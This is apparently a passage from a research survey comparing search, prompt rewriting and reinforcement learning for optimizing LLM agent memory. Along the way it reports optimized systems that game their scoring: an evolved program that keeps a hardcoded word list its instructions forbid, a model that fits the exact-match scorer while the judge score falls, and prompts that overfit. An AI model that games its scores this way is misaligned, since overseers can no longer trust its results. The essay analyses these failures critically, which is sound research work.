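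The reflector's instructions forbid hardcoded word lists, but the best ALFWorld program contains one, which turns "rinse" and "wash" into "clean" and "chill" into "cool". Pan and colleagues acknowledge that evolution can drift towards such shortcuts. Their checks catch programs that crash, run too long or return too much text, but the score doesn't penalize word lists, so a program that has one and wins more games stays in the pool and is more likely to become a parent. The word list is harmless here, but a developer who tells the reflector never to store health data would be relying on the same kind of instruction. To enforce that rule, the developer would need to check each program for violations before letting it compete.

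### ALMA and a phase that does not count

*Learning to Continually Learn via Meta-learning Agentic Memory Designs* (Xiong, Hu and Clune, 2026) describes ALMA, a search over memory designs for agents that play text-based games. Besides ALFWorld, the games are a text adventure, a puzzle in which the player can change the rules, and a dungeon crawl. The reflector, which the paper calls the Meta Agent, writes each memory design as code. It used GPT-5, while the agent that played the games used the much weaker GPT-5-nano.

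ALMA evaluates each design in two phases. In the collection phase, the agent plays half of the games without access to memory. After each game, the design receives the full record and the result, and determines what to save in the store. Xiong and colleagues say that task success is not the goal of this phase. In the deployment phase, the agent plays the other half with access to the store, which no longer changes. The design's score is the share of these games that the agent wins.

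Writing to memory during the collection phase therefore does not lower the score, and all of its benefit comes later. In the two-session example, the slope would be 0.4, as with a recorded conversation. But ALMA also cannot select for how the agent plays while it gathers experience, because no design influences the collection games. For example, it cannot select for spending a few extra moves exploring a house, as a person who expected to return might do. Selection affects only what a design extracts from a finished game and how it uses the result.

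Xiong and colleagues also have a mode in which the store keeps changing during deployment, so a memory can alter how the agent plays, and the new game then alters the memory. They used this mode in one of their final tests but left it out of the search to reduce the variance of the scores. The search therefore did not select designs for how well they influence the experience they later learn from.

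### Credit for a retrieved memory

ALMA's reflector assigns credit in more detail than M★'s does. It is instructed to sort every memory a design retrieved into one of four groups: useful, potentially useful, irrelevant or confusing, and empty or badly formatted. It must explain how each useful memory would help and trace the fault behind each irrelevant one to the code. It also examines an earlier suggestion alongside the change in score that followed, and derives principles to adopt and pitfalls to avoid.

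These labels apply only to memories that the design retrieved. If the design never stored the location of a key, or stored it but never retrieved it, there is nothing to label. The reflector may still detect that the agent searched for the key in the wrong room, but it has to infer the cause without a label.

The labels also come from reading rather than an experiment, so they may miss that a relevant-looking memory made no difference or that an odd-looking one prevented a mistake. A more direct test would replay the game several times with and without the memory and compare the results. This would require many more games per memory, probably too many for a whole search, but a developer could use it on a sample to check whether the labels are reliable.

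### Open-ended against greedy selection

ALMA produced 43 designs in 11 steps. At each step it drew up to five earlier designs as starting points, based on

$$s_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda(f_i-f_0)}}-\alpha\log(1+t_i).$$

Here $f_i$ is the success rate of design $i$, $f_0$ is the success rate without memory, and $t_i$ is the number of times the search has drawn design $i$. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of success, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the penalty for repeated draws. A softmax turns the resulting values into probabilities, so the search can be more likely to draw a moderately good design that it has rarely tried than the best design so far.

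In terms of the Price equation, the penalty weakens the link between a design's score and its number of descendants. This reduces selection on the multi-session score during the search, though the search still returns the highest-scoring design at the end. Xiong and colleagues argue that the looser selection preserves useful intermediate designs. On the way to the best design for the puzzle game, the reflector added mechanisms, such as a check on object properties, that did not always raise the score immediately but supported later improvements.

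To test this, they also ran a greedy version on ALFWorld that always built on the highest-scoring design. GPT-5-nano won 12.4% of the test games with the design from the open-ended search and 11.9% with the greedy one. The first figure has a standard error of 0.5 points, so the difference could easily be noise. With the same two designs, GPT-5-mini won 87.1% and 77.1%.

Both searches selected designs by their results with GPT-5-nano, and with that model the greedy search did about as well as the open-ended one. The open-ended search did better only with a model that neither search had used. The greedy search's stricter selection may have fitted its design too closely to the weaker GPT-5-nano. The difference may also be luck, since the standard errors come from replaying the games and not from repeating the search. M★'s five runs on LoCoMo show that a repeated search can give quite different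 results.

Averaged over the four games, the GPT-5-nano agent won 6.1% of the time without memory, 8.6% with the best hand-made design and 12.3% with ALMA's designs. With GPT-5-mini, the figures were 41.1%, 48.6% and 53.9%. ALMA's designs beat the hand-made ones in most of the results, although Xiong and colleagues report that they did so on every benchmark. On the puzzle game, there was a tie when the agent used GPT-5-nano, and when it used GPT-5-mini, a hand-made design won 38.0% of the games against 33.3% for ALMA's.

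### MemEvolve and the price of writing

*MemEvolve* uses research tasks in which an agent searches the web for an answer. Each task counts as a session, and 20 of the 60 tasks in a round are repeated from the previous round. Every task counts towards the score, including those in which the agent has little to remember. This is closer to the conditions of a working agent than the setup in M★ or ALMA, because a memory write can lower the score on one task and raise it on a later one, and the total includes both effects.

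A design *dominates* another if it is at least as good on task success, cost and delay, and better on at least one of them. The search ranks the designs by dominance, starting with those that no other design dominates. It then orders designs of equal rank by task success and keeps the top one.

This rule favors cheap designs less than it appears to. Suppose design X solves 40 tasks at 10 cents and 700 seconds each, and design Y solves 39 at 5 cents and 400 seconds each. Neither dominates, because X solves more tasks but Y is cheaper and faster. Both have the top rank, and X wins because it solved one more task. In general, a design with the most successes can be dominated only by another design with equally many. Since only one design survives each round, the search always picks one with the most successes, and cost and delay can matter only when designs tie on successes.

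The published results are consistent with this. With the evolved memory, the cost per task stayed roughly the same or fell, but the delay rose from 505 to 693 seconds on one benchmark, from 523 to 773 on another and from 252 to 332 on a third. In the two-session example, a search with this rule would save the note even if writing it made the first session much slower, as long as the agent still completed that session.

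The search ran on the TaskCraft benchmark, where the evolved memory raised the success rate from 69.67% to 72.00% for one agent program and from 64.00% to 67.67% for another. Because the evolved memory also helped on other benchmarks, *MemEvolve* concludes that the search found principled designs rather than brittle rules tied to one task. However, the search tried only a few designs. Each round also builds only on the three new variants, so the search would continue from the best of them even if all three were worse than their parent.

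In one run, the starting design could not take in new experience because its authors had fixed its contents and format. In the first round, one candidate split each task record into nine kinds of skill. Another candidate, which won the round, stored records at four levels and used a model to filter out irrelevant memories during retrieval. By the third round, the winning design also saved reusable tools and periodically cleaned up its database.

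The reflector introduced writing to memory here, and selection then chose between ways of doing it. Any sensible score would probably have led to a similar outcome, since a memory that stores nothing new is an obvious fault to a language model asked to diagnose it. Selection may have had more influence on the amount of detail, because that was the main difference between the two candidates.

### Advice in place of facts

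Many of the evolved memories hold advice rather than facts about the past such as the nut allergy. The ALFWorld program in M★ gives the agent steps to follow. ALMA's designs for the puzzle and dungeon games keep libraries of strategies and draw up plans, while those for the other two games store details such as room layouts. One design from *MemEvolve* offers guidance for each stage of a task. In one example, it suggested that the answer might be in an image on a travel website, and the agent found it there.

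All of this advice is addressed to the agent and is reasonable to remember in a game or a search task, but it affects how a developer can audit the system. In M★, the standing advice is part of the program, so a developer who inspected only the store would miss it. The program places the advice ahead of the retrieved entries in the same marked block, so the agent has no clear way to tell a general rule from a record of something that happened. The reflector's instructions describe the advice as "often the highest-leverage change", which steers the search toward changing it.

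Advice of this kind could also include standing rules about users, such as "suggest a simpler version of the task when the user seems impatient". None of the benchmarks in these searches has a user who reacts to the agent, so their scores could not favour such a rule. As a precaution against unwanted behaviour, Xiong and colleagues ran the generated code in an isolated environment and had people check the learned designs for harmful actions such as *prompt injection*, in which text given to a model contains hidden commands. They expect to need more systematic inspection as the method grows.

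### Separating selection from the reflector's ideas

The winning programs write notes that help in later sessions, as cross-session pressure would predict, but a language model asked to design a good memory would write programs that do this anyway. The ablations in M★ and ALMA vary how strictly the search favours high scores, but none of them uses a search that ignores the scores. Such a search would choose parents at random, show the reflector the same code without any results, and return one of the finished programs at random. Comparing that program's notes with the winners' notes would show how much selection and feedback added.

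None of the three searches was compared with one that selects on a session-local score, meaning a score for each session's own task. In ALMA, the collection games are the same for every design apart from chance, so selecting on their results would be random. LoCoMo has no task within a session to score. In MemEvolve, a developer could empty the store after every task, but then no write could ever help, and the search would at most select for lower expense.

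LongMemEval would suit the comparison better, because its simulated users mention facts that matter later while asking for help with something else. For example, one search could select for handling a request about car insurance well, and the other for later recalling which car the user bought. Both would start from the same programs and use the same reflector, but in the session-local search the reflector must not see failures on later questions. Comparing the share of incidental facts that each winning policy saves would then measure the cross-session pressure. At M★'s price for LoCoMo, five runs of each search would cost about $250 in total, although LongMemEval's longer histories would raise that.

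The length of the history also limits which designs a search can favour. *MemPro*, a related project that evolves the whole memory pipeline as a program, is motivated by the concern that a fixed pipeline can stop suiting a store as it grows. In MemEvolve's search, the store never holds the experience of more than 60 tasks, so a design that becomes slow or unreliable after 600 is not penalised. To select for memory that stays useful that long, a search would have to include histories of 600 tasks, or at least simulate them with a pre-filled store.

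## Experiments that rewrite only prompts or retrieval settings

The M★ search that rewrote only instructions could not change what the agent stored. Several other studies test wording more fairly by keeping the architecture fixed and letting a language model edit the agent's instructions for what to save, based on how well the agent answers later questions.

### Rewriting the list of things to remember

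In AMemGym, the benchmark with simulated users, the instructions for writing memories affect later answers fairly directly. Cheng and colleagues used the lowest-scoring memory set-up, in which GPT-4.1 mini keeps a list of labelled facts in its own prompt. As the conversation goes on, the model returns new or revised facts, and a line of code merges them into the list, overwriting any old fact that has the same label. The prompt for this step contains a section called "Types of Information to Remember", with seven items such as plans, health and work. A reflector rewrites only that section.

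In each cycle, the agent talks with the simulated user and answers the test questions. The reflector then receives the current section with a summary of feedback and returns a new version, which replaces the old one whether or not it is better. No candidates compete, so the selection term of the Price equation is zero, and later sessions can influence the prompt only through what the reflector reads.

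Cheng and colleagues compared three conditions. In the baseline, the section never changes. With question-only feedback, the reflector receives the test questions but not the agent's answers. With complete feedback, it also receives the agent's answers and the correct ones. Their example of complete feedback also lists the user's changed circumstances, for example, that she now mentors through a series of workshops. These details identify the fact the agent should have saved, which the reflector in M★ mostly had to infer.

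| Feedback | Memory score | Failures of writing | Failures of reading | Failures of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompt unchanged | 0.172 | 29.3% | 24.2% | 11.8% |
| Questions only | 0.197 | 29.1% | 23.5% | 11.0% |
| Complete | 0.197 | 26.3% | 23.7% | 13.6% |

To find the cause of each wrong answer, the researchers ask the agent about the user's circumstances after every period. If the agent knows all the facts a question needs and still answers wrongly, they classify the error as a failure to use what it knows. Otherwise, they check what the agent knew at the nearest point where it wrote to memory, which separates facts it never saved from facts it later lost.

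Every wrong answer falls into one of these groups, so the rates add up to the share of wrong answers. That share is 65.3% in the baseline and 63.6% with either kind of feedback. Complete feedback made the agent save more of the relevant facts, but failures of use also rose, which cancelled its advantage over question-only feedback. Part of that rise is automatic, because an answer counts as a failure of use only if the agent has the facts it needs.

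The gain of 0.025 in the memory score is larger than the variation between repeated runs of models without a memory system, but Cheng and colleagues don't report the variation between runs for the rewriting experiment. Question-only feedback produced the same score as complete feedback, and they did not test a reflector that rewrites the section without any feedback, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from showing the reflector the agent's failures.

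A separate check measures the agent's memory more directly. GPT-4.1 reads the memory and a list of claims about the user's new circumstances, and the score is the share of claims it marks as supported. Cheng and colleagues report that this score rose most with complete feedback, which is consistent with the drop in writing failures. But the claims come from the same facts that the test questions depend on, so neither this check nor the memory score would fall if an agent stopped saving a fact that no question covers, such as a nut allergy.

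The edits in the published prompts became quite specific. The starting section told the agent to "Recall preferences for dining, travel, hobbies, and other services." By the tenth period, the matching item had become "Record Activity, Service, and Volunteering Preferences" and mentioned accessibility features and aids. The benchmark tracks, among other facts, how mobile the user is when she volunteers. The evolved prompts also contain phrases such as "choir logistics" and "themed watch parties". These edits fit the benchmark, or at least its simulated user.

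For an assistant with a single user, that may be what the developer wants, since someone who volunteers every week will probably ask about volunteering again. But AMemGym repeats its questions, so feedback from one period predicts the next period more closely than it would with a real user.

Rewriting the list closed only about a fifth of the gap between the weakest memory set-up and the strongest. The same model scored 0.203 with the whole conversation in its prompt and 0.291 with the best version of a searchable external store.

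### Turning failed answers into edits

Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking How to Remember*, edit two prompts at once. Their system, TriMem, stores the original dialogue, a set of facts extracted from it and a profile of each person. An extraction prompt $p_e$ controls the facts and a profile prompt $p_\psi$ controls the profiles. With $\phi=(p_e,p_\psi)$ as the part of the memory policy that can change, the objective is

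$$\phi^*=\arg\min_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(q,a^*)\sim D}\,\big[-\mathrm{Score}\big(q,\mathrm{LLM}(q,R_\phi(q)),a^*\big)\big].$$

Here $q$ is a question from the set $D$, $a^*$ is its correct answer, and $R_\phi(q)$ is what the system retrieves. A language model or a measure such as F1 provides the score. Minimizing the negative score maximizes the multi-session score on a recorded benchmark, with all the reward at the end. The two prompts affect the score only through $R_\phi$.

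No derivative with respect to a prompt exists, so Sun and colleagues use TextGrad, in which a language model suggests edits that serve as gradients. The update is $p^{(t+1)}=p^{(t)}\oplus g^{(t)}$, where $g^{(t)}$ is the suggestion and $\oplus$ means applying it to the text. The notation resembles gradient descent, but the method has no step size and does not guarantee that an edit raises the score.

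Claude Opus 4.6 reads the results of a complete run and traces wrong answers to one of two prompts. It attributes lost details to the extraction prompt, and failures to combine facts into a judgment about a person to the profile prompt. Its instructions are to look for repeated patterns, add only a few rules per round and keep the advice "domain-general". Sun and colleagues ran this process on two LoCoMo conversations with a small model, Qwen3-8B, as the agent. Scores rose until the fourth round and fell in the fifth. The researchers suggest that the prompts had become too detailed for the models to follow.

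The search's reported additions include instructions to turn relative times into dates, keep separate facts in separate entries and preserve exact adjectives in profiles. The final extraction prompt contains the rule "If one dialogue mentions 3 activities, create 3 entries." That rule is sound advice for any store that an agent will search. The rule about adjectives is more specific to the benchmark, because LoCoMo includes questions about which traits one speaker would attribute to another, and F1 gives credit for matching the exact words.

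Another rule requires the agent to name things that a speaker only describes, because "future queries will search by name, not by description". If someone says that she studies for 25 minutes and then rests for five, the agent should also save the name "Pomodoro technique". The rule is explicitly meant to make saved memories useful in later sessions. The published text does not mark which rules the search added, so this one may have been in the prompt before the search began.

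The examples attached to this rule, which include a company that made the props for the Harry Potter films and a national park with lakes in northern Minnesota, are so specific that they look like answers to particular questions. The prompt gives no source for them. If they came from conversations outside the two used for development, the prompt would contain hints about the test. The same rule tells the agent to record "obesity risk" when a person often overeats and gains weight. LoCoMo cannot penalize such an entry, but a real user might object to an assistant that stores medical conclusions she never stated.

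With GPT-4.1 mini, TriMem reached an average F1 of 54.3 on LoCoMo, compared with 50.3 for the best competing system. The largest difference was on questions that need general knowledge, where TriMem scored 43.9 and that system scored 24.5. A rule that adds names from general knowledge should help with these questions. However, TriMem also has a new architecture, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tuned prompts. When Sun and colleagues removed the profiles, TriMem's score on these questions fell to 34.3, so the profiles account for part of the advantage.

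TriMem's architecture also makes it less important for the extraction prompt to capture every detail. Each fact points to the lines of dialogue it came from, and the agent reads those lines along with the fact. Dropping a detail during extraction does little harm as long as some entry points to the lines that contain it. Removing the original dialogue lowered the average F1 from 54.3 to 49.0.

### One conversation and one later question

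*Self-Evolving LLM Memory Extraction Across Heterogeneous Tasks* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of memory writing more cleanly. An extraction model reads one conversation $c$ under a prompt $P$ and produces a short memory text, $m=\mathrm{LLM}_e(P,c)$. A second model answers a later question $q$ with that text in its context, $\hat y=\mathrm{LLM}_g(q,m)$, and a scoring rule gives a reward between 0 and 1. Because there is no search through a memory store and the answering model stays the same, any difference in scores between two prompts must come from what the extraction model wrote, apart from chance.

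They built a benchmark in this form from 18 existing datasets, covering conversations about personal matters, problem solving, and multi-step tasks. The search used 330 examples from 15 of them. Its starting prompt had an empty section for memory types and a limit of five memories per conversation.

The researchers compared four automated methods that start from this prompt. GEPA rewrites it based on five examples at a time. ACE treats the prompt as a collection of rules and adds, changes or deletes individual rules. MemEvolve's procedure, adapted here to edit only the prompt, analyses 35 examples per round and tests three new versions against the old one. The researchers' method, CluE, follows MemEvolve but first sorts the examples by the kind of information worth saving, analyses each group separately and then merges the recommendations. The table gives the average score, in percent, on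 new examples from the same 15 datasets. It omits ACE, whose overall average was slightly below that of the starting prompt.

| Extraction prompt | Personal conversations | Problem solving | Many-step tasks | All datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 34.2 | 46.5 | 30.4 | 37.8 |
| Starting prompt | 58.8 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 46.0 |
| Mem0's hand-written prompt | 73.3 | 46.0 | 31.6 | 48.5 |
| GEPA | 56.6 | 50.1 | 37.2 | 47.5 |
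| MemEvolve | 63.7 | 49.5 | 30.9 | 47.1 |
| CluE | 65.7 | 51.9 | 35.2 | 50.0 |

Simply asking for notes raised the overall average by 8.2 points, and the best search added another 4.0. On personal conversations, none of the searches matched the prompt Mem0's developers wrote by hand for that purpose. CluE's advantage is that one prompt covers different kinds of conversation.

Yang and colleagues inspected the prompts to see why the methods differ. GEPA's prompt had filled up with examples from ALFWorld, the household game, which was only one of the 15 datasets. They attribute this to GEPA's small batches, which bias the prompt towards the most recent examples. The prompt was overfitted to ALFWorld, which explains why it did well on many-step tasks but worse than the starting prompt on personal conversations. CluE filled the empty list with headings such as "User Preferences & Emotional Context"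 and "Translation & Stylistic Requirements". These categories are general, although they also reflect the mixture of training datasets.

The gains depended on how poor the starting prompt was. When the researchers began with a better prompt, which defined two broad types of memory, GEPA found no improvement. ACE and MemEvolve made the prompt slightly worse on the researchers' measure of relative gain, while CluE still improved it. When the researchers repeated the experiment from the empty list with Gemini 3 Flash as the extraction model, CluE's advantage over the starting prompt shrank from 4.0 points to 1.5, and all four searches lowered the score on many-step tasks. A stronger model apparently writes decent notes from a bare request, which leaves less for a search to improve.

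In a further test, the agent accumulated notes over a sequence of tasks and retrieved one note for each new task. On an arithmetic puzzle, the agent scored 35.4% without memory, 29.6% with the starting prompt and 50.8% with CluE's prompt. On ALFWorld, it scored 63.7% without memory and 67.3% with CluE's prompt, a difference of about one standard deviation. The searches had used only single conversations for training, so these results suggest that better extraction rules can still help when notes build up. Yang and colleagues chose these two tasks because CluE had already beaten MemEvolve on them, so the results probably overstate its advantage.

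### Edits that cannot reach the store

*Evaluating Long-Term Memory for Long-Context Question Answering* (Terranova, Ross and Birch, 2025) also optimizes a prompt on LoCoMo, but its memory store contains the raw utterances and its optimizer changes only the instructions for answering. The study therefore shows what happens when feedback from later questions can change how the agent answers but not what it saves.

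The agent starts with a prompt that asks it to "write a short answer for the following question in a few words" and answers all the questions about the first LoCoMo conversation. A model then works in batches of five, identifying which parts of the prompt caused errors and rewriting those parts. The agent uses the final prompt for the other nine conversations.

GPT-4o mini's F1 fell in every category of answerable questions, including from 31.8 to 13.2 on questions that combine several utterances. On the adversarial questions, which the conversation does not answer, it rose from 84.3 to 93.1. Optimization seems to have made the agent decline to answer more often. Qwen2.5-7B got worse on both kinds of question, while Llama 3.2-3B, which started from very low scores, improved on both.

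Terranova and colleagues found that the new prompts focused too closely on particular examples and repeated their instructions, even though the optimizer was instructed not to mention particular people or events. They describe the outcome as overfitting. Comparing the old and new prompts on a few held-out questions would probably have revealed the problem before the new prompt was used on the other nine conversations.

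On a benchmark of meeting summaries, the same procedure raised Llama's F1 from 8.9 to 20.5 and GPT-4o mini's from 20.0 to 21.8. The reference summaries are longer than the starting prompt allowed, and the optimized prompts permitted more detail. This correction is useful, but it concerns only the form of the answer, not memory.

### When a failed question triggers a new extraction

The diagnosis loop in *EvolveMem* mostly tunes how the agent reads its memory store, and the system automatically reverses harmful changes. F1 on LoCoMo rose from 30.5% to 54.3% over seven rounds.

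Unlike the AMemGym experiment, this loop uses the score to decide which edits to keep and which to reverse. This selection is only as reliable as the measurement. A change with no real effect has about an even chance of looking like an improvement, so a few useless changes may remain after seven rounds.

Tuning how the agent reads memories doesn't affect what it writes, except when the diagnosis shows that the store lacks information needed to answer a question. The system then extracts memories from the conversations again. For example, if the agent suggests marzipan in session 5 because it never saved a nut allergy mentioned in an earlier session, the second extraction can add the allergy to the store.

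This method links a later failure to an earlier write more directly than the other prompt studies do, where a failure can only change a general rule. However, the system needs the original conversations to extract from them again, and a working agent may not have them, for example if the service deletes transcripts for privacy. Even where the transcripts exist, the correction comes after the user has received the bad recipe.

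If the second extraction just adds entries, only that store improves, and the agent will overlook the next user's allergy in the same way. If it also changes the extraction instructions or settings, the agent may write memories differently for every user. Only the second case would put cross-session pressure on the memory policy itself.

### How far wording moves the writes

The experiment by Yang and colleagues measures the effect of wording most clearly, because only the extraction prompt differs between conditions. They also tested the finished prompts on questions from LongMemEval, which the searches had never used. The model answered 20.5% of them correctly without memory and 46.0% with notes from the starting prompt. Accuracy fell to 29.7% with ACE's prompt and 35.1% with GEPA's, but rose to 56.8% with MemEvolve's and 63.1% with CluE's. The test had 176 questions, so each score has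 a standard error of about four points, far less than the range between the prompts.

Prompt edits alone can change how useful an agent's notes are by more than 30 points on the same conversations. ACE and GEPA started from the same prompt as CluE, but their optimized prompts produced less useful notes than the original because the optimization had adapted them to other tasks. In AMemGym, where the edited section was already detailed, the same kind of editing reduced writing failures by only three points.

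These figures measure whether the notes help with later questions. They don't show whether an evolved prompt changes the notes in other ways, such as by adding more private details or dropping facts that no benchmark asks about. A researcher could check this by running the first and last versions of a prompt over the same transcripts and comparing the entries. AMemGym's consistency check would suit this comparison if the list of claims included facts unrelated to any test question.

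## Comparisons between search and reinforcement learning

In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, edits to a single prompt changed the share of correct answers by more than 30 points. Testing whether reinforcement learning would change an agent's notes as much, and in the same direction, requires keeping the agent, sessions and score fixed and changing only the optimizer. No published study seems to have done this cleanly with a multi-session score. One system comes close because it uses both search and reinforcement learning. The other evidence comes from studies that apply reinforcement learning to memory and from a comparison of the two methods on tasks that need no memory store.

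### Training writes on later answers

*Memory-R1* (Yan, Yang et al., 2025) trained a language model to maintain a memory store. For each new fact from a conversation, the model looks at the related entries and then adds, updates or deletes an entry, or does nothing. A second model, whose weights stay fixed at this stage, then uses the store to answer a question. The reward is 1 if the answer matches the key exactly and 0 otherwise, so nobody has to label a memory operation as right or wrong.

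The researchers used two policy-gradient methods. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) limits how far each update can move the model. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples a group of outputs for the same input and compares their rewards. Output $i$ with reward $r_i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

and training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose the model responds four times to the remark about the nut allergy and saves it twice. If the later question about a cake gets a correct answer only in those two cases, the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If the model saves the allergy all four times, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Selection has the same limit when all candidates behave alike.

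The reward in Memory-R1 covers a fairly short span. For each turn of a LoCoMo conversation, GPT-4o mini builds a temporary store from the preceding turns (24 in the paper's text, 50 in its pseudocode). The trained model then handles the current turn, and the reward comes from questions linked to that turn. LoCoMo has about 22 turns per session, so the store holds notes from only one or two sessions. The reward therefore doesn't reflect whether a write would survive 20 more sessions of edits or later crowd a full store.

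Yan and colleagues trained on 152 questions and tested on 1,307 others, using LLaMA-3.1-8B. The GRPO version reached a judge score of 62.74%, compared with 45.68% for Mem0. A model that only learned to imitate GPT-5's behaviour reached 58.76%, higher than the PPO version's 57.54%. Imitation therefore produced about three quarters of GRPO's gain over Mem0 without any reward from later answers. Yan and colleagues also trained the answering model, and that training alone raised the judge score from 47.82% to 62.74%, so the gain over Mem0 is weak evidence of how much the memory writes improved.

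The model also learned to fit the scorer. In a comparison across model sizes, GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's F1 from 29.36 to 41.31, while its judge score fell from 58.38% to 57.46%. An exact-match reward favours short answers that use the answer key's wording, and a search that uses F1 would favour them too.

In one published example, training changed how a model updated its memory. The memory store recorded that a woman named Joanna was allergic to most reptiles and to animals with fur, and she then mentioned allergies to turtles and cockroaches. The untrained model deleted the old entry and wrote that she was allergic to turtles and cockroaches. The trained model kept the old facts and added the new ones, although it listed cockroaches among the reptiles. A reflector could probably have prevented the deletion by adding an instruction to the prompt that a new allergy does not cancel an old one.

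### Rewarding the write immediately

*MemReader* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents MemReader-4B, a small model that, for each user message, chooses whether to save a fact, hold an incomplete one until more details arrive, search the memory store to resolve a reference, or ignore the message. It was trained first by imitation on about 7,000 examples generated by a stronger model, then with GRPO on another 3,000.

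The reward depends on whether the output has a valid format, the chosen actions match the teacher's, and the text is short. When the model saves something, a language model also compares the entry with a reference version for correctness, completeness and invented details. A wrong decision to save carries the heaviest penalty. Kang and colleagues write their objective as a discounted sum over turns, but no part of the reward depends on a later question. Holding back incomplete facts can link up to ten turns into one training example, which is far shorter than a LoCoMo conversation.

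This resembles the short-sighted training with overseer approval that Farquhar and colleagues propose. The teacher judges whether a fact will be worth having without seeing any later session, and the reward is based on that judgment. The model would learn to save a nut allergy because the teacher would have saved it.

With GPT-4.1 mini as both the answering model and the judge, MemReader-4B scored 81.42% on LoCoMo, compared with 77.33% after imitation alone. On LongMemEval, the scores were 83.00% and 80.00% respectively, a difference of 15 questions out of 500. A much smaller model from the same project, trained without reinforcement learning, scored 79.56% on LoCoMo and 80.20% on LongMemEval.

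According to *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026), reinforcement learning optimizes memory decisions by their long-term effects. MemReader-4B is a counterexample. Developers have a practical reason to build such systems, since one reward at the end of a long conversation is hard to divide among hundreds of decisions. Trained on LoCoMo, the model in *Mem-T* (2026) gained about four points of F1 from plain GRPO and another five from denser rewards along the way. *SkillOS* (2026) reports that most training of this kind covers only short series of tasks. In practice, reinforcement learning may therefore optimize memory less for distant sessions than a search that scores each policy at the end of a complete conversation.

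### GEPA against GRPO

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, ran the main direct comparison between prompt search and GRPO. GEPA, one of the prompt optimizers that Yang and colleagues tested, keeps a pool of prompts. At each step it samples a prompt that scores best on at least one validation question, favouring those that do so on many. It runs the prompt on a few training examples, and a reflector edits the prompt after reading the records, the scores and any written feedback. The new version enters the pool only if it beats its parent on the same examples, and GEPA then scores it on all the validation questions.

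GEPA and GRPO started from the same system, which ran on Qwen3 8B, and optimized it on the same six tasks. GEPA changed the prompts and GRPO changed the weights. GRPO used 24,000 *rollouts* (scored runs of the system) for each task.

| Task | Start | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 | 3,593 |
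| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (delegating a task without leaking private data) | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math (mathematics) | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 | 1,839 |

GEPA beat GRPO on five tasks, by 0.7 to 19 points, and lost by six points on AIME-2025. GEPA averaged 54.85, compared with 48.91 for GRPO and 45.23 for the starting prompts. The outcome depends on the settings, since a GEPA variant that also merges prompts scored 28.23 on IFBench, well below the starting prompt.

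Both optimizers used the same score, but GRPO received only that number for each rollout, while GEPA's reflector also read what the system had done and, where the task allowed it, an explanation of the score. GEPA used most of its rollouts only to choose between candidates, and needed between 79 and 737 training rollouts per task to find its best prompts. The experiment therefore shows the value of reading failures at least as much as the value of selection.

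GRPO's win on AIME-2025 suggests that some skills are hard to convey in an instruction. Deciding what to write down is probably easier to describe in words than solving competition problems, so a prompt search might do relatively well on memory. This is a guess, because none of the six tasks spans more than one session. HotpotQA comes closest, since the system writes its second search query from a summary of what the first search found, but it keeps nothing for the next question. When Pan and colleagues used GEPA as a baseline for their memory search, they added a vector database to one version because GEPA has no lasting store of its own.

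*Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) compares reinforcement learning alone with training that adds a round of GEPA after every six steps of reinforcement learning. Its problems, in areas such as mathematics, physics and fact-checking, are also separate questions rather than series of sessions.

### Both optimizers on one multi-session score

*MemSkill* (Zhang, Long and colleagues, 2026) combined the two optimizers in a memory system for LoCoMo. The system has a collection of written *skills*, each a short instruction for one way of handling memory. A *controller* made of small neural networks chooses which skills apply to a session. A large language model with fixed weights reads the session and the chosen skills, then writes to the store. A second fixed model, the *designer*, serves as the reflector.

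PPO trains the controller on one reward per conversation, the score $R$ on training questions that the system answers from the finished memory store after processing every session. The choice made in session $t$ of $T$ therefore gets credit $\gamma^{T-t}R$. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, a choice in the first of 27 sessions would count 77% as much as one in the last, but with a factor of 0.9 it would count only 6% as much.

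After every 100 training steps, the designer reads a sample of questions that the system keeps getting wrong and makes up to three changes to the skills. If the average reward near the end of the next 100 steps doesn't beat the best so far, the system returns to the earlier skills. The written skills are therefore selected using the same kind of score that trains the controller.

Zhang and colleagues removed each optimizer in turn. They trained every version with LLaMA-3.3-70B, then tested most of them with Qwen3-Next-80B without further training. The table gives judge scores on LoCoMo.

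| Version | LLaMA | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Trained controller and evolving skills | 53.82% | 54.14% |
| Trained controller, four fixed skills | 46.50% | 36.15% |
| Random choice of evolving skills | 48.43% | 42.84% |
| A prompted model chooses among evolving skills | 46.34% | not tested |

Reinforcement learning alone (46.50%) and search alone (46.34%) scored about the same, and the combination scored higher than either. But the test set has only two conversations, with roughly 300 answerable questions in total, so each score has a standard error of about three points, and the scores appear to come from single runs.

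The two reduced versions were also handicapped. The version that used only reinforcement learning had four fixed skills, so its controller had almost nothing to decide. The controller chose three of the four in training, but the standard setting at test time is seven, so the language model may have received all four whatever the controller had learned. The gradient-free version used a prompted model to choose skills, which was a poor method. With the finished collection of skills, the prompted model scored 48.73%, while picking the skills closest in meaning to the session scored 50.80%. A search with a better way of choosing skills might well have beaten the version that used only reinforcement learning.

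The system also differs from most reinforcement learning on language models because the gradients change only the small networks, while the model that writes the notes stays fixed. Some of the emphasis on future usefulness was there before either optimizer ran, since the original skill for adding an entry already included an instruction to use it for information that is "stable and likely useful later".

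### Runs, feedback and what carries over

The table sets these systems beside ALMA, the search over memory code for text-based games.

| Method | Scored runs | Feedback from a run | What changes | Use with another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-R1 | Repeated samples on 152 questions | One number | Model weights | Each model needs its own training |
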